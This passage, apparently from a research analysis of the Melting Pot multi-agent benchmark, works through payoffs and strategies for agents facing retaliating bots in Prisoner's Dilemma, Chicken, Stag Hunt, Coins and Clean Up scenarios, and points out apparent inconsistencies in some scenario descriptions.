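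The game's mechanics suggest the same. A player has to collect its items before an encounter, and any other player can then fire at it. Even a bot that kept a separate record for each partner might therefore collect red items to punish the focal agent and run into an innocent bot first. Reading the scripts in Google DeepMind's repository would settle the question. Researchers could also test it by having a focal agent defect once and then avoid all other players, and watching whether the number of bots collecting red items grows.

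Economists have studied this kind of chain reaction in communities whose members keep changing partners. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that a community of self-interested agents can sustain cooperation even if each one knows only what has happened to it. If an agent cheats one partner, others punish it, so it has reason to behave well even towards a partner it may never meet again. Camera and Gioffré (2013), in *A tractable analysis of contagious equilibria*, derived exact formulas for players' expected payoffs in infinitely repeated games once such punishment has begun.

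For eight players, a simple model gives a good idea of the speed. Assume that each encounter pairs two players at random, that the agent always defects, and that each bot turns after one defection. When i bots have turned, there are i + 1 defectors and 7 − i cooperators, so the chance that the next encounter turns another bot is (i + 1)(7 − i)/28. The expected number of encounters before all seven have turned is

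$$\sum_{i=0}^{6} \frac{28}{(i+1)(7-i)} \approx 18$$

Each encounter involves two of the eight players, so this is about 4.5 encounters per player. The whole population would be defecting before the agent had met most of the bots.

The agent would also have exploited few of the bots. Once i bots have turned, the agent is one of i + 1 defectors, each equally likely to turn the next bot, so it can expect to exploit 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/7, or about 2.6 bots. Other bots turn the rest, which are already defecting when the agent meets them. The table compares the results with those for separate memories, where the agent meets every bot.

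| Game and strategy | Break-even, separate memories | Break-even, retaliation spreads | Points after 15 encounters, separate | Points after 15 encounters, spreading | Points for cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, always defect | 14 encounters | about 5 | 43 | 25 | 45 |
| Chicken, hawk on each bot that is still a dove | 21 encounters | about 8 | 51 | 38 | 45 |

When retaliation spreads in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a near tie becomes a heavy loss. In Chicken, it reverses the result, so the agent does better by always playing dove, even in a short episode. Agapiou and colleagues recommend this strategy for an agent facing seven hair-trigger bots.

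The difference is greatest for an agent that defects only once, in its first encounter. If each bot has its own memory in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent gains 2 points from defecting, then meets the same bot about twice more in a 15-encounter episode, for a net loss of 2 points. If retaliation spreads, only two or three of its 14 later encounters will be with bots that still cooperate. It then loses about 21 points even if it makes the best response to every bot, and more if it keeps cooperating with bots that have started defecting.

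The least tolerant bot in a mixed group is especially important because, once it turns, its defections count against the other bots' limits. If each bot's limit is equally likely to be one, two or three, a group of seven has a 94% chance of containing at least one hair-trigger bot, with a limit of one, and a group of five has an 87% chance. An agent that tests each of seven unfamiliar bots with a single defection will therefore almost certainly start a wave of retaliation. Even if all seven were two-strikes bots, each would have only one strike left after the test, and the next mistake by any player could set one off.

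In the groups with three focal agents, one agent can provoke the bots and lower the other two agents' scores. The score averages all three, so it doesn't show which agent was responsible. The focal agents can limit the damage if they recognize one another. On average, two-sevenths of a focal agent's encounters are with other focal agents, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma these can still earn each agent 3 points after every bot has started defecting. If all three cooperated with one another and defected on the bots, each would average about 1.6 points per encounter, compared with 1 if they defected on everyone.

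## Bots that can be won back: tit-for-tat, noisy tit-for-tat and bots that yield to punishment

The two-player versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt include bots that the agent can win back, unlike grim-trigger bots, which never cooperate again once they start defecting. The scenario numbers are the same in all three games. Scenario 5 has a tit-for-tat bot. Scenario 6 has a noisy tit-for-tat bot, which sometimes defects when plain tit-for-tat would cooperate. The bots in scenarios 8 and 9 start by exploiting the agent. If the agent punishes them, they switch to plain tit-for-tat in scenario 8 and noisy tit-for-tat in scenario 9.

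Anatol Rapoport's tit-for-tat won Axelrod's first tournament, ahead of 13 other entries and a random player, according to the *Overview of strategies* in the documentation for Axelrod, an open-source Python library.

### One defection and what follows

Suppose an agent defects once on a tit-for-tat bot in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The table shows how three agents play from that point. Each cell gives the agent's choice, then the bot's (C for cooperate, D for defect), then the agent's points.

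| Encounter | Agent returns to cooperating | Agent copies the bot's last choice | Agent keeps defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D, C: 5 | D, C: 5 | D, C: 5 |
| 2 | C, D: 0 | C, D: 0 | D, D: 1 |
| 3 | C, C: 3 | D, C: 5 | D, D: 1 |
| 4 | C, C: 3 | C, D: 0 | D, D: 1 |
| Long-run average | 3 | 2.5 | 1 |

The first two agents both cooperate in encounter 2 while the bot retaliates. In encounter 3, the first agent keeps cooperating despite the retaliation, and mutual cooperation resumes. The second agent defects in response, the bot retaliates again, and the two take turns exploiting each other for the rest of the episode. Agapiou and colleagues warn of these "cycles of recrimination" and recommend forgiveness to escape them. In *Hypothetical Minds*, Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024) observed language-model agents falling into these cycles too.

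The cost of a single defection therefore depends mostly on what the agent does afterwards. These are the agent's totals for 50 encounters with pure choices:

| Agent's play | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates throughout | 150 | 200 | 150 |
| Defects once, then cooperates | 149 | 194 | 151 |
| Alternates, starting with a defection | 125 | 50 | 175 |
| Defects throughout | 54 | 100 | 5 |

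In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that defects once against a tit-for-tat bot and then cooperates while the bot retaliates loses one point, whereas a single defection against a hair-trigger bot loses it at least 96. An agent whose play counts as defection in 2% of encounters would therefore lose little against the tit-for-tat bot. Tit-for-tat also deters defection less. Defecting and then cooperating through the retaliation earns 5 points and then 0, compared with 3 and 3 for cooperating throughout, so defecting is better whenever the agent's discount factor per encounter is below 2/3. The threshold against a hair-trigger bot is 1/2.

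An agent that always defects scores 54 points against either bot. Its score doesn't show which one it met, because the tit-for-tat bot had only defection to copy.

Alternation is much worse for the agent in Stag Hunt. One player always hunts stag alone, so the agent averages 1 point, half of what it would get if both players hunted hare. A pair caught in this cycle is therefore likely to end up hunting hare permanently.

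An agent loses little by ending lasting mutual defection, though. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it has to cooperate once while the bot still defects, which loses it 1 point, and from the next encounter it earns 3 points instead of 1. If it stays in mutual defection with a tit-for-tat bot for 30 encounters, it avoids that loss but misses out on nearly 60 points. In Stag Hunt, the agent loses 2 points by cooperating first and then gains 2 per encounter.

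### When the bot defects by design

The agent can keep the plain tit-for-tat bot cooperating by never defecting. That isn't enough with the noisy bot, which will sooner or later defect even on a partner that has always cooperated. Agapiou and colleagues liken this to the "trembling hand" of game theory, where a player means to make one move but makes another. They call the bot's defections relatively frequent but give no rate.

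An agent that itself plays strict tit-for-tat copes badly with accidental defections. The Axelrod library's *Include noise* shows two tit-for-tat players cooperating for three rounds, taking turns defecting for four, and then defecting on each other for good. The alternation starts when the first player defects by mistake in round 4. In round 8 the second player defects when it should have cooperated, so both players then have a defection to copy.

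The Melting Pot bot errs only by defecting when it should cooperate, so the pair drifts toward defection. Suppose the bot makes this error in 10% of the encounters where it should cooperate, and the agent copies it exactly. The two cooperate for about ten encounters, then take turns defecting for about 20, and after that neither cooperates again. Over 50 encounters, the agent averages about 90 points, while an agent that ignores the errors and always cooperates averages 135. In Stag Hunt, the same two agents would average about 101 and 180.

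Leibo and colleagues noted that a tit-for-tat style of play would do well against the conditional cooperators in the 2021 Prisoner's Dilemma. This holds for partners that defect only when provoked, but tit-for-tat is a poor strategy for scenario 6.

How much should an agent forgive? Generous tit-for-tat cooperates after a defection with some fixed probability, and the Axelrod library gives a formula for it:

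$$g = \min\left(1 - \frac{T-R}{R-S},\; \frac{R-P}{T-P}\right)$$

T is the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for being exploited. With Melting Pot's values of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the two terms are 1/3 and 1/2, so g is 1/3, the smaller of the two. A partner could gain by defecting once and then cooperating again if the forgiving player forgave more than a third of defections, and by defecting all the time if it forgave more than half.

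With the same 10% slip rate, an agent that forgives one defection in three gets about 128 points, most of the way from 90 to 135. Other remedies target the cycle itself. Omega tit-for-tat, a variant in the Axelrod library's *Source code for axelrod.strategies.titfortat*, looks for alternating deadlocks and tries to break them.

An agent still scores best against this bot by always forgiving it, because the bot never exploits anyone on purpose. If the agent answers an accidental defection with its own, it gains 1.9 points on average in the current encounter but loses 2.7 in the next. An agent that would tolerate any defection therefore scores highest in scenarios 5 and 6 of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

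### Chicken rewards taking turns

Against the tit-for-tat bot in Chicken, an agent that alternates between hawk and dove gets 5 points and 2 points in turn, for an average of 3.5, while an agent that always plays dove gets 3. Agapiou and colleagues describe alternation as the successful play against this bot, so the top-scoring agent provokes retaliation in every second encounter.

This doesn't hurt the bot, which gets 2 points when the agent plays hawk and 5 when it plays hawk itself, so it also averages 3.5. A hawk and a dove get 7 points between them, while two doves get 6. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector and a cooperator get only 5 between them, so the same pattern of choices hurts both players. A strict tit-for-tat agent that makes one mistake would fall into the cycle in either game, but it would look like a failure in the Prisoner's Dilemma and a success in the hawk-dove game.

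The alternating agent plays dove whenever the bot plays hawk, which shows that it isn't highly aggressive, even though a count of provocations would rate it that way. An agent trying to escalate would play hawk in those encounters too, and would finish with 5 points instead of 175.

The advantage of alternating depends on pure choices, however, and the starting items rule those out. Let a be the weight the agent still carries on the choice it is not trying to make, and b the same for the bot. Averaging the payoffs over the cycle and subtracting what a steady dove would earn gives

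$$\text{gain per encounter from alternating} = (1 - 8a)\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - b\right)$$

With pure choices, alternating gains half a point. The gain falls to zero when a is 1/8, which is the agent's weight if it adds six items of its chosen colour to the starting pair. Alternating loses about 0.05 points per encounter if both players collect five items, and gains about 0.04 if both collect seven. Over 50 encounters, that adds up to a loss or gain of two or three points. The designers' recommendation is right for the payoff matrix, but on the map a patient dove will score about as well unless the agent collects a lot before each encounter. Researchers therefore can't tell from a score near 150 whether an agent is alternating or playing patient dove.

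Agents need a different skill to handle noise in Chicken than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the agent plays hawk on its turn and the bot mistakenly plays hawk too, both get nothing, and the bot will play hawk again next time because it copies the agent. An agent that keeps alternating then plays dove and gets its 2 points, so it loses one good encounter to the mistake. If the agent copies the bot instead, it plays hawk again and the two are stuck at zero. The designers therefore advise the agent to return to the alternation quickly.

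### Bots that stop exploiting only when punished

The bots in scenarios 8 and 9 defect from the start. In their notes on the Prisoner's Dilemma, the designers call such bots "corrigible", meaning that a partner can make them switch to tit-for-tat by defecting on them. The notes don't specify how many defections this takes, or whether the bot's first move after switching is to cooperate or to copy the defection that made it switch.

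We can roughly estimate the stakes by assuming that the bot copies even a single defection. All three agents in the table cooperate in the first encounter. The second agent punishes the bot once, offers cooperation in the third encounter, and from the fourth plays whatever suits the game, which in Chicken means alternating.

| Agent's play over 50 encounters | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt | Chicken |
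|---|---|---|---|
| Never retaliates | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Retaliates once, then makes peace | 142 | 190 | 170 |
| Retaliates and never stops | 49 | 98 | 2 |

An agent that always cooperates gets a perfect 150 from the tit-for-tat bot in the Prisoner's Dilemma and nothing from this one. Comparing the two scenarios therefore separates restrained agents from passive ones. Both leave a cooperative partner alone and do well with it, but only a restrained agent also does well against an exploiter, because it defends itself.

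Punishing the bot is easier than returning to cooperation afterwards. If the agent keeps punishing the bot once it has switched to tit-for-tat, the bot has only defections to copy. Agapiou and colleagues write that the agent can safely cooperate after verifying that the bot is "consistently cooperating". Taken literally, this can't work, because a tit-for-tat bot cooperates consistently only with a partner that is already doing so. The agent has to cooperate first and may have to accept one more encounter at 0 points. Under the table's assumptions, strict tit-for-tat fails because the agent and the bot each wait for the other to cooperate first.

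"Punish" refers to different acts in the three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt, punishing a defector is also the agent's best reply, as it is after a grim trigger. In Stag Hunt the punishment doesn't hurt the bot, so the script apparently responds to the agent's choice and not to any loss. An agent could therefore convert both bots just by protecting itself, without trying to change their behaviour.

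In Chicken, the agent has to give up 2 points to punish a hawk by playing hawk itself. Against a grim-trigger bot this was a sign of escalation, but in scenario 8 the designers recommend it, and the agent earns the points back within two or three encounters. The difference is that a grim-trigger bot plays hawk because the agent provoked it, while the bot in scenario 8 plays hawk unprovoked. Any count of hawk plays that lose the agent points should therefore record whether the agent had provoked the bot.

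In Scenario 9, the agent should punish the bot's early defections and forgive its later ones, which are only slips. It can tell them apart by how the bot behaved before. Suppose the agent at first thinks that an exploiter and a noisy tit-for-tat bot are equally likely, and that the noisy bot slips 10% of the time. If the agent cooperates in the first encounter and the bot defects, the chance that the bot is an exploiter rises to 91%. If the same thing happens in the second encounter, the chance rises to 99%. A single defection after ten cooperative encounters is much more likely to be a slip.

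Economists and psychologists have built this kind of inference into a strategy. In 2025, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, described a player that values its partners' points in proportion to its belief that they value others in the same way:

$$U_i = R_i + \sum_{j \ne i} B_{ij} R_j$$

R is a player's payoff, and B_ij is player i's current estimate of the probability that player j shares its utility function. Player i updates that estimate after every move, allowing for the chance that the move was an error. Refusing to cooperate with someone who has just cooperated counts as a sign of selfishness, but refusing to cooperate with someone who has just refused may only be fair retaliation, so it lowers the estimate less.

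The team simulated evolution with this player competing against tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat and other fixed strategies in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. When the player was absent, unconditional defection took over unless errors were rare and games were long. Adding it let cooperation survive at much higher error rates. The result supports the idea that inferring a partner's reasons works better than any fixed rate of forgiveness. But the player had a complete list of the strategies it might meet, which agents in Melting Pot are not allowed to have. Moves in the simulations were also unambiguous, whereas an agent in Melting Pot has to judge a mixture of red and green items.

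### Partners that copy without punishing

In two Bach or Stravinsky scenarios, 4 and 5 of the two-player version, the bot plays tit-for-tat by repeating the agent's last choice. The rule has a different effect here because the payoffs are different. Both players get nothing unless they choose the same composer. If they do, the player who prefers that composer gets 3 points and the other gets 2.

An agent that always picks its favourite composer earns 3 points per encounter once the bot starts copying it, and the designers recommend this strategy. The bot earns 2 points and never punishes the agent, whatever it picks. The agent does badly only if it keeps changing its choice. If it alternates between the composers, the bot copies its previous choice each time, so the two never match and the agent earns nothing.

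An agent that alternates its moves against a partner that copies its last move thus averages 3.5 points in Chicken, 2.5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 1 in Stag Hunt and 0 in Bach or Stravinsky. The copying partner is therefore a useful control. If an agent does poorly with tit-for-tat bots and also fails to settle on one composer with the copying partner, it probably cannot keep track of how its partner responds to it. If it does settle on one composer but still defects repeatedly against the tit-for-tat bot, researchers have better reason to look for the cause in how it treats its partners.

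### Whether the agent makes amends

Once triggered, a grim-trigger bot keeps defecting even if the agent tries to restore cooperation. A tit-for-tat bot cooperates again as soon as the agent does, so its scenarios can show whether an agent that has broken cooperation will restore it, which permanent punishment hides.

The agent doesn't know which bot it has provoked, but it can find out by risking only a few points. Suppose it is in mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma with 20 encounters left. It can cooperate twice and see whether the bot starts cooperating too. If the bot is a grim trigger, the agent loses 2 points. If the bot is tit-for-tat, the agent gains 37 points over the rest of the episode. The attempt is therefore worth making if the agent thinks there is more than about a 5% chance that the bot will return to cooperating.

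An agent that doesn't try to win the bot back is therefore making a mistake that lowers its reward, but it isn't necessarily hostile. It may have missed the change in the bot's behaviour, or everyone it trained with may have ignored such offers. An agent can also win the bot back without responding to the retaliation. If it nearly always cooperates, it will appear to make amends after an accidental defection just by behaving as usual. The evidence of a response is better when an agent defects fairly often but cooperates more in the encounters just after a retaliation than at other times. Even this is ambiguous in Chicken, because dove is the best reply to a hawk, and an agent that backs down may intend to play hawk again as soon as the bot returns to dove.

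## Timed punishment in Coins and withdrawn help in Clean Up

Most of the retaliating bots in Coins, a two-player game, forgive the agent after a fixed time, unlike tit-for-tat bots. In Clean Up, where seven players share a polluted river, the bots retaliate only by refusing to help any longer. In both games, players help or harm each other continuously through where they go and what they do there, rather than in separate encounters as in the matrix games.

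### The rules of Coins

Two players walk around a room where coins appear at random places. Each coin is one of two colours, one for each player. A player gets 1 point for any coin it picks up. If the coin is in the other player's colour (a "mismatched" coin), the other player loses 2 points.

In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, which first appeared in 2017, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2022) introduced the game with these rewards on a five-by-five board. They wanted a bot that would do in such a game what tit-for-tat does in the Prisoner's Dilemma. At every step, their bot estimates how much its partner has gained by departing from the cooperative policy. Once the running total passes a threshold, the bot defects just long enough to make the partner lose more than it gained, then returns to cooperating.

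In their tests, a partner that always cooperated with this bot earned 33 points more per game than one that always defected. Against a grim-trigger bot, the cooperative partner earned 59 points less than the defector. The grim bot treated any departure from its own version of cooperation as a defection, so it behaved almost like a bot that always defects. Melting Pot's Coins bots avoid this problem by counting mismatched coins. A player either takes a mismatched coin or doesn't, so these bots don't need the threshold on a mixture of items that bots in the matrix games need.

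Coins has the same incentives as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose coins appear one at a time, each colour is equally likely, and a coin that both players want goes to each of them half the time. Two cooperators, who take only their own colour, then average R = 0.5 points per coin, and two defectors, who take everything, average P = 0. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) gives the same two values, but it also gives a lone defector 1.5 points and its victim −0.5. Those figures can't be right under this assumption, because no player can earn more than 1 point from one coin. The defector gets every coin of its own colour and half of its victim's, so the correct values are

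$$T = \tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = \tfrac34, \qquad S = \tfrac12\left(\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot (-2)\right) = -\tfrac14$$

The order T > R > P > S still holds, so the correction doesn't change the conclusion. Defecting raises a player's score by a quarter of a point per coin and lowers its partner's by three quarters, whatever the partner does.

An agent can notice retaliation more easily in *Coins* than in the matrix games. According to the *Coins* page in the documentation for meltingpot-pz, a PettingZoo port, the map is 136 pixels square and each player sees an area of 88 by 88 pixels, or about 42% of the map, at a time. The port also gives each player a separate signal at the step when its partner takes one of its coins.

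### Four ways of punishing

Coins has three scenarios with partners that never change their behaviour and four with retaliators. Agapiou and colleagues call the retaliators "generous" or "harsh" depending on how many mismatched coins they tolerate, and "strong" if they begin their punishment with a spiteful phase.

| Scenario | Bot | Trigger | Spiteful phase | Defecting phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
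| 1 | Generous | Three mismatched coins within 150 steps | None | 150 steps |
| 2 | Harsh | One mismatched coin | None | 100 steps |
| 3 | Generous, strong | Three mismatched coins within 150 steps | 75 steps | 75 steps |
| 4 | Harsh, strong | One mismatched coin | 50 steps | 50 steps |

In the defecting phase, the bot collects coins of either colour. In the spiteful phase, it goes for the agent's coins first.

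Only the harsh strong bot's forgiveness depends on what the agent does during the punishment. It moves from spite to ordinary defection if the agent has stopped taking its coins, and returns to cooperation if the agent is still not taking them 50 steps later. The generous strong bot restarts the whole sequence if the agent takes another three coins within 150 steps. The notes contain no information on whether the other two bots count coins taken during a punishment towards the next one.

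The description of episode length probably contains an error. It gives a minimum of 300 steps, then a 0.05% chance of ending after every further 100, which would make the average episode about 200,000 steps long. A 5% chance (a probability of 0.05) would make the average about 2,300 steps, which is much more plausible.

At that length, the harsh bot could punish an agent about 18 times in one episode if the agent takes every coin it can. With timed punishment, researchers can therefore see whether an agent provokes its partner less after the fifth punishment than after the first, which they couldn't do with a grim trigger.

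### Does full cooperation maximise the score?

Agapiou and colleagues write that, against all four retaliators, the agent maximises its score by collecting only its own colour. That can't be strictly true of the generous bots, because an agent can take two of their coins in every 150 steps, for 2 extra points, without triggering the punishment.

How much this matters depends on how many coins appear. The port's documentation shows a regrowth setting of 0.0005. If that is the chance per square per step, a 17-by-17 map gets at most 14 new coins per 100 steps, or seven of each colour. The table shows the agent's points per 1,000 steps against three partners at that rate, still assuming that each player wins half of the coins they compete for.

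| Agent takes | Unconditional cooperator | Generous bot (scenario 1) | Harsh bot (scenario 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own colour | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Its own colour, plus two of the bot's coins together every 150 steps | 83 | 83 | 13 |
| Every coin it can | 105 | 38 | 23 |

The two unpunished coins raise the agent's score against the generous bot by nearly a fifth. Lerer and Peysakhovich anticipated this problem, noting that a higher threshold makes their bot more robust to errors but "relaxes the incentive constraints" on its partner.

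The designers' advice is right for the harsh bots as long as more than one coin of each colour appears per 100 steps. An agent that takes one of the bot's coins gains a point, then averages zero points over the 100 steps in which both players take every coin. Cooperating would have earned it 7 points in that time. The last row of the table assumes that coins taken during a punishment don't count towards the next one. If they do count, an agent that takes every coin is almost always under punishment and averages close to zero against either bot.

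The advice also holds for an agent that doesn't know which retaliator it has met. If the partner could be either the generous bot or the harsh one, taking two coins every 150 steps is worthwhile only when the chance of meeting the harsh bot is below about 19%.

An agent would have trouble finding the allowance anyway. It cannot train with the bot, and it would have to remember when it took each mismatched coin over the last 150 steps, while the baseline agents in Melting Pot 2.0 learned from sequences of only 100 steps. An agent that occasionally takes a mismatched coin without ever provoking a generous bot has therefore probably stayed within the limit by chance, not by working out the rule. Researchers should record mismatched coins and triggered punishments separately, since an agent can take many mismatched coins without triggering any punishment.

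### What a spiteful phase adds

The term "strong reciprocator" comes from research on human cooperation, where it describes someone who is willing to reward cooperators and punish norm-breakers at their own expense, with no prospect of a later return. Cooperation flourishes in laboratory games where people can pay to punish free riders, and breaks down when they can't. Critics think the effect may be an artefact of the laboratory. Evidence from repeated games also indicates that costly punishment increases cooperation without increasing the group's average payoff.

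The bots reproduce the behaviour of retaliation but not its motives. Agapiou and colleagues write that the spiteful bot "hurts itself to hurt its partner", but it still gets 1 point for every coin it takes of the agent's colour. It hurts itself by passing up coins of its own colour on the way.

For a rough upper estimate of how much spite lowers each player's score, suppose the spiteful bot wins every race for the agent's coins and ignores its own, while the agent takes only its own colour. Over 100 steps, the bot gets seven points from seven coins and the agent loses 14 points. If the bot instead took whatever it could, it would get 10.5 points and the agent would lose 3.5. Choosing spite over ordinary defection therefore lowers the bot's score by 3.5 points and the agent's by 10.5.

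Spite should deter an agent more because it causes a greater loss, provided the agent can connect that loss with its own actions. Spite is also easier to recognise as punishment, because a spiteful bot walks past its own coins to reach the agent's, which a greedy player wouldn't do. A bot that takes coins of both colours behaves just as a greedy player would, so the agent might conclude that its partner has been selfish all along.

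The generous bots in scenarios 1 and 3 are a good pair for testing whether the severity of punishment matters. They have the same trigger and punish for the same total of 150 steps, differing only in whether the first half is spiteful. If an agent provokes the spiteful bot less often after the first punishment, severity is probably the reason. The harsh pair is less useful because the strong bot also waits for the agent to stop.

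The agent can behave spitefully too, escalating during a punishment by passing over nearer coins of its own colour to reach the bot's. An agent that just keeps taking the bot's coins may not be escalating, since each coin earns it a point. To tell the difference, researchers would need to know which coins the agent could reach at each moment, and the score doesn't record this.

Lerer and Peysakhovich showed that timed punishment can work without spite. They trained new agents against partners with fixed policies, which were their retaliating bot, an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector. The agents learned to cooperate with the retaliating bot but to take every coin when playing with either of the others. However, these agents had thousands of games to discover the punishment, whereas Melting Pot's focal agents first meet the bots in the test.

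### Bots that stop helping

In Clean Up, players get 1 point for each apple they eat, and apples grow faster when the river is clean. Pollution builds up constantly, and beyond a certain level no apples grow. A player can remove some of the pollution with a cleaning beam but has to leave the orchard to use it, so each player scores more by eating while the others clean. Players can also "zap" one another with a different beam, which removes the victim from the game for 50 steps.

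The bots in scenarios 4 to 8 clean only when enough other players are cleaning.

| Scenario | Focal agents | Bots | Other cleaners each bot requires | Bot's behaviour at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 2 | Waits for others |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 | Waits for others |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 3 | Waits for others |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 3 | Waits for others |
| 8 | 6 | 1 | 2 | Cleans for at least 200 steps |

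The designers call the bots that require three other cleaners "suspicious" and the one in scenario 8 "nice", but these labels aren't opposites. "Suspicious" refers here only to the higher threshold. In writing on repeated games, it usually describes a strategy that opens by defecting, which would make the bot in scenario 4 suspicious as well. "Nice" is Axelrod's term for a strategy that is never the first to defect, and the nice bot differs from the one in scenario 4 only in how it starts. Focal agents can exploit its help for the first 200 steps without cleaning, but they must clean to keep that help afterwards.

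When a Coins bot defects, the agent loses 2 points for every coin the bot takes, and the agent's total can fall below zero. A Clean Up bot retaliates by no longer cleaning, which takes no points from anyone and leaves the focal agents with the river they would have had without the bot. The bot loses apples too, because it shares the orchard.

It is also hard to hold one agent responsible for provoking the bot, because the effect of leaving depends on how many others are cleaning. In scenario 4, the bot's condition fails if one of exactly two cleaning focal agents leaves, but still holds if one of three leaves. An agent may also have left simply because there were ripe apples to eat.

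The designers' advice suggests that the bots keep cleaning for some time after their condition for helping fails. The designers write that two players cleaning together produce the best apple growth, so in scenario 4 one focal agent should stay in the river beside the bot. But a bot that requires two other cleaners would stop as soon as only one remained, so the advice makes sense only if the bot continues for a while and the focal agents meet its condition again now and then. The same is true of the two bots in scenario 5, which supposedly keep the river nearly clean enough by themselves, although each would have only one other cleaner beside it.

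Such a delay would make the sanction harder to notice, and the river adds a further delay. In meltingpot-pz's *Clean Up*, there is a 50% chance at each step that one more patch of river becomes dirty, so the apples dwindle gradually after the bot leaves. The port's map measures 30 by 21 squares, and a player sees less than a fifth of it, so an agent eating in the orchard may not see the river. The port provides a count of how many other players cleaned at each step, but an agent without that count may notice only that apples have become scarce.

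Even an agent that sees the bot leave the river can't be sure why. In scenarios 2 and 3, the bots switch between cleaning and eating every 200 steps, whatever anyone else does, which makes these scenarios useful controls. If focal agents return to the river just as often when a turn-taking bot leaves as when a conditional cleaner does, they are probably responding to the lack of cleaning and not to retaliation. Agapiou and colleagues also warn that in scenario 3, where the bots begin by eating, some focal populations might become "overly focused on punishment" and score badly. They would then be zapping players that were about to clean.

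### Two agents, three cleaners

The description of scenario 7 is inconsistent. The focal agents are supposed to clean once at the start "with at least three individuals", but only two focal agents take part. If all five bots wait for three other cleaners, the two agents can never get them to clean.

The rest of the description is correct. Once all five bots are cleaning, each has four others cleaning with it, one more than it requires, so all five continue. The focal agents can then eat for the rest of the episode.

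The scenario might still start if the threshold in the code is two instead of three, or if a bot fires its cleaning beam by mistake. With two focal agents cleaning, one stray bot would bring the total to the three cleaners that each of the other four bots requires. The scenario's configuration file would show which threshold the bots use. Until someone checks it, a low score in scenario 7 shouldn't count against the focal agents, who may have cleaned together as the designers intended and got no response.

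Even if the scenario works as intended, it is a weak test of retaliation, because the two focal agents can stop contributing without losing any help.

Agents in the NeurIPS 2023 contest used conditional cleaners similarly. *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, which accompanies the paper by Trivedi and colleagues, describes a scenario in which the bots cleaned once one focal agent had started. The focal agents lined up at different places on the map to recognise one another, got the bots to clean, and then switched to eating.

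One of the leading teams wrote its policy by hand. The two focal agents nearest the water became cleaners. One left for the orchard after seeing at least two other players in the water in the last 20 steps, and the other after seeing at least three. Both also left if they had seen no dirt for 20 steps, and returned to cleaning after three steps in the grass without seeing an apple. Their return could get a bot that had stopped helping to start again, even though the rule that triggered it depends only on apples. Good results with conditional cleaners are therefore weak evidence that an agent responds to retaliation.

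### Why zapping bots say less about provocation

The bots in Territory and Commons Harvest are much more violent. In Territory, where players earn points by painting walls in their own colour, a player hit twice by a zapping beam loses all its walls and is out for the rest of the episode. In Commons Harvest, players eat apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby, and some bots zap anyone who comes close.

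These bots learned their behaviour in training and have no scripted condition for retaliating. The aggressors in Territory learned from the game's ordinary rewards, but they became aggressive because they trained alongside players that earned a bonus for zapping. The designers produced the zapping bots in the open version of Commons Harvest in the same way. They also trained peaceful bots for comparison by penalising them whenever they zapped.

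An aggressor in Territory often invades its neighbours' areas whether or not they have provoked it. If it zaps the focal agent, researchers learn little about what the agent did beforehand. The aggressor also gains from attacking, because eliminating a rival frees walls to claim. In Coins, however, researchers can trace a harsh bot's punishment to the mismatched coin that set it off, and they know the bot was meant to keep cooperating otherwise.

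Other bots zap in defence. In the closed version of Commons Harvest, apples grow in rooms with a single entrance, and a bot that controls a room usually guards the corridor. In Commons Harvest: Partnership, two players must defend a room together, and some bots are good partners that zap intruders. An agent that enters such a room has arguably provoked the bot, but the bot's response comes from a learned policy, which may depend on distance, position or whether the beam is ready to fire. The designers give no rule for telling an intrusion from a harmless approach.

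Scenarios 4 and 5 of Territory: Inside Out, a version played in a maze of walls, come closest to retaliation. The bots claim moderate areas and mostly tolerate their neighbours. The designers write that in scenario 5 the bots "sometimes defend themselves if attacked", and that the agent can do well there by claiming a large territory. An agent that expands at these bots' expense may therefore be following the designers' advice, and it may or may not meet resistance.

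Researchers could still learn from these games by comparing scenarios. In the open version of Commons Harvest, five focal agents meet two zapping bots in scenario 0 and two peaceful ones in scenario 1. If the focal agents keep further away from the zapping bots, they are responding to danger. To show that the agents avoid provoking the bots, researchers would first have to establish which acts make an attack more likely. For example, they could place a scripted player near a bot and vary only whether the player zaps first.

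## How an agent could come to avoid provocation

An agent's weights stay frozen during a Melting Pot test, so it can avoid provoking a bot in only two ways. It may bring a habit from training, such as cooperating with every stranger, or it may adapt within the episode if its recurrent memory lets it recognise that its partner retaliates. Only the habit helps against a hair-trigger bot, but either can help against tit-for-tat bots and the timed punishers in Coins.

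### Whether self-play produces retaliators

A selfish agent learns restraint most directly by losing points when it defects, which requires some of its training partners to retaliate. For Coins and each two-player version of Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt, Agapiou and colleagues trained five agents together, drawing two of them for each episode. Each agent trained for a billion steps, or roughly half a million episodes. No scripted partners took part, so agents could face retaliation only if some of the five learned to retaliate.

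Selfish learners don't readily become retaliators. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, worked out why for a simple Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating costs a player c and gives its partner b. A player cooperates with probability p after its partner has cooperated and with probability q after its partner has defected. The difference r = p − q measures how strongly it reciprocates. If player 1 cooperates in a fraction x₁ of rounds, player 2 cooperates in a fraction q₂ + r₂x₁, and player 1 earns

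$$b(q_2 + r_2 x_1) - c\,x_1 = b q_2 + (b r_2 - c)\,x_1$$

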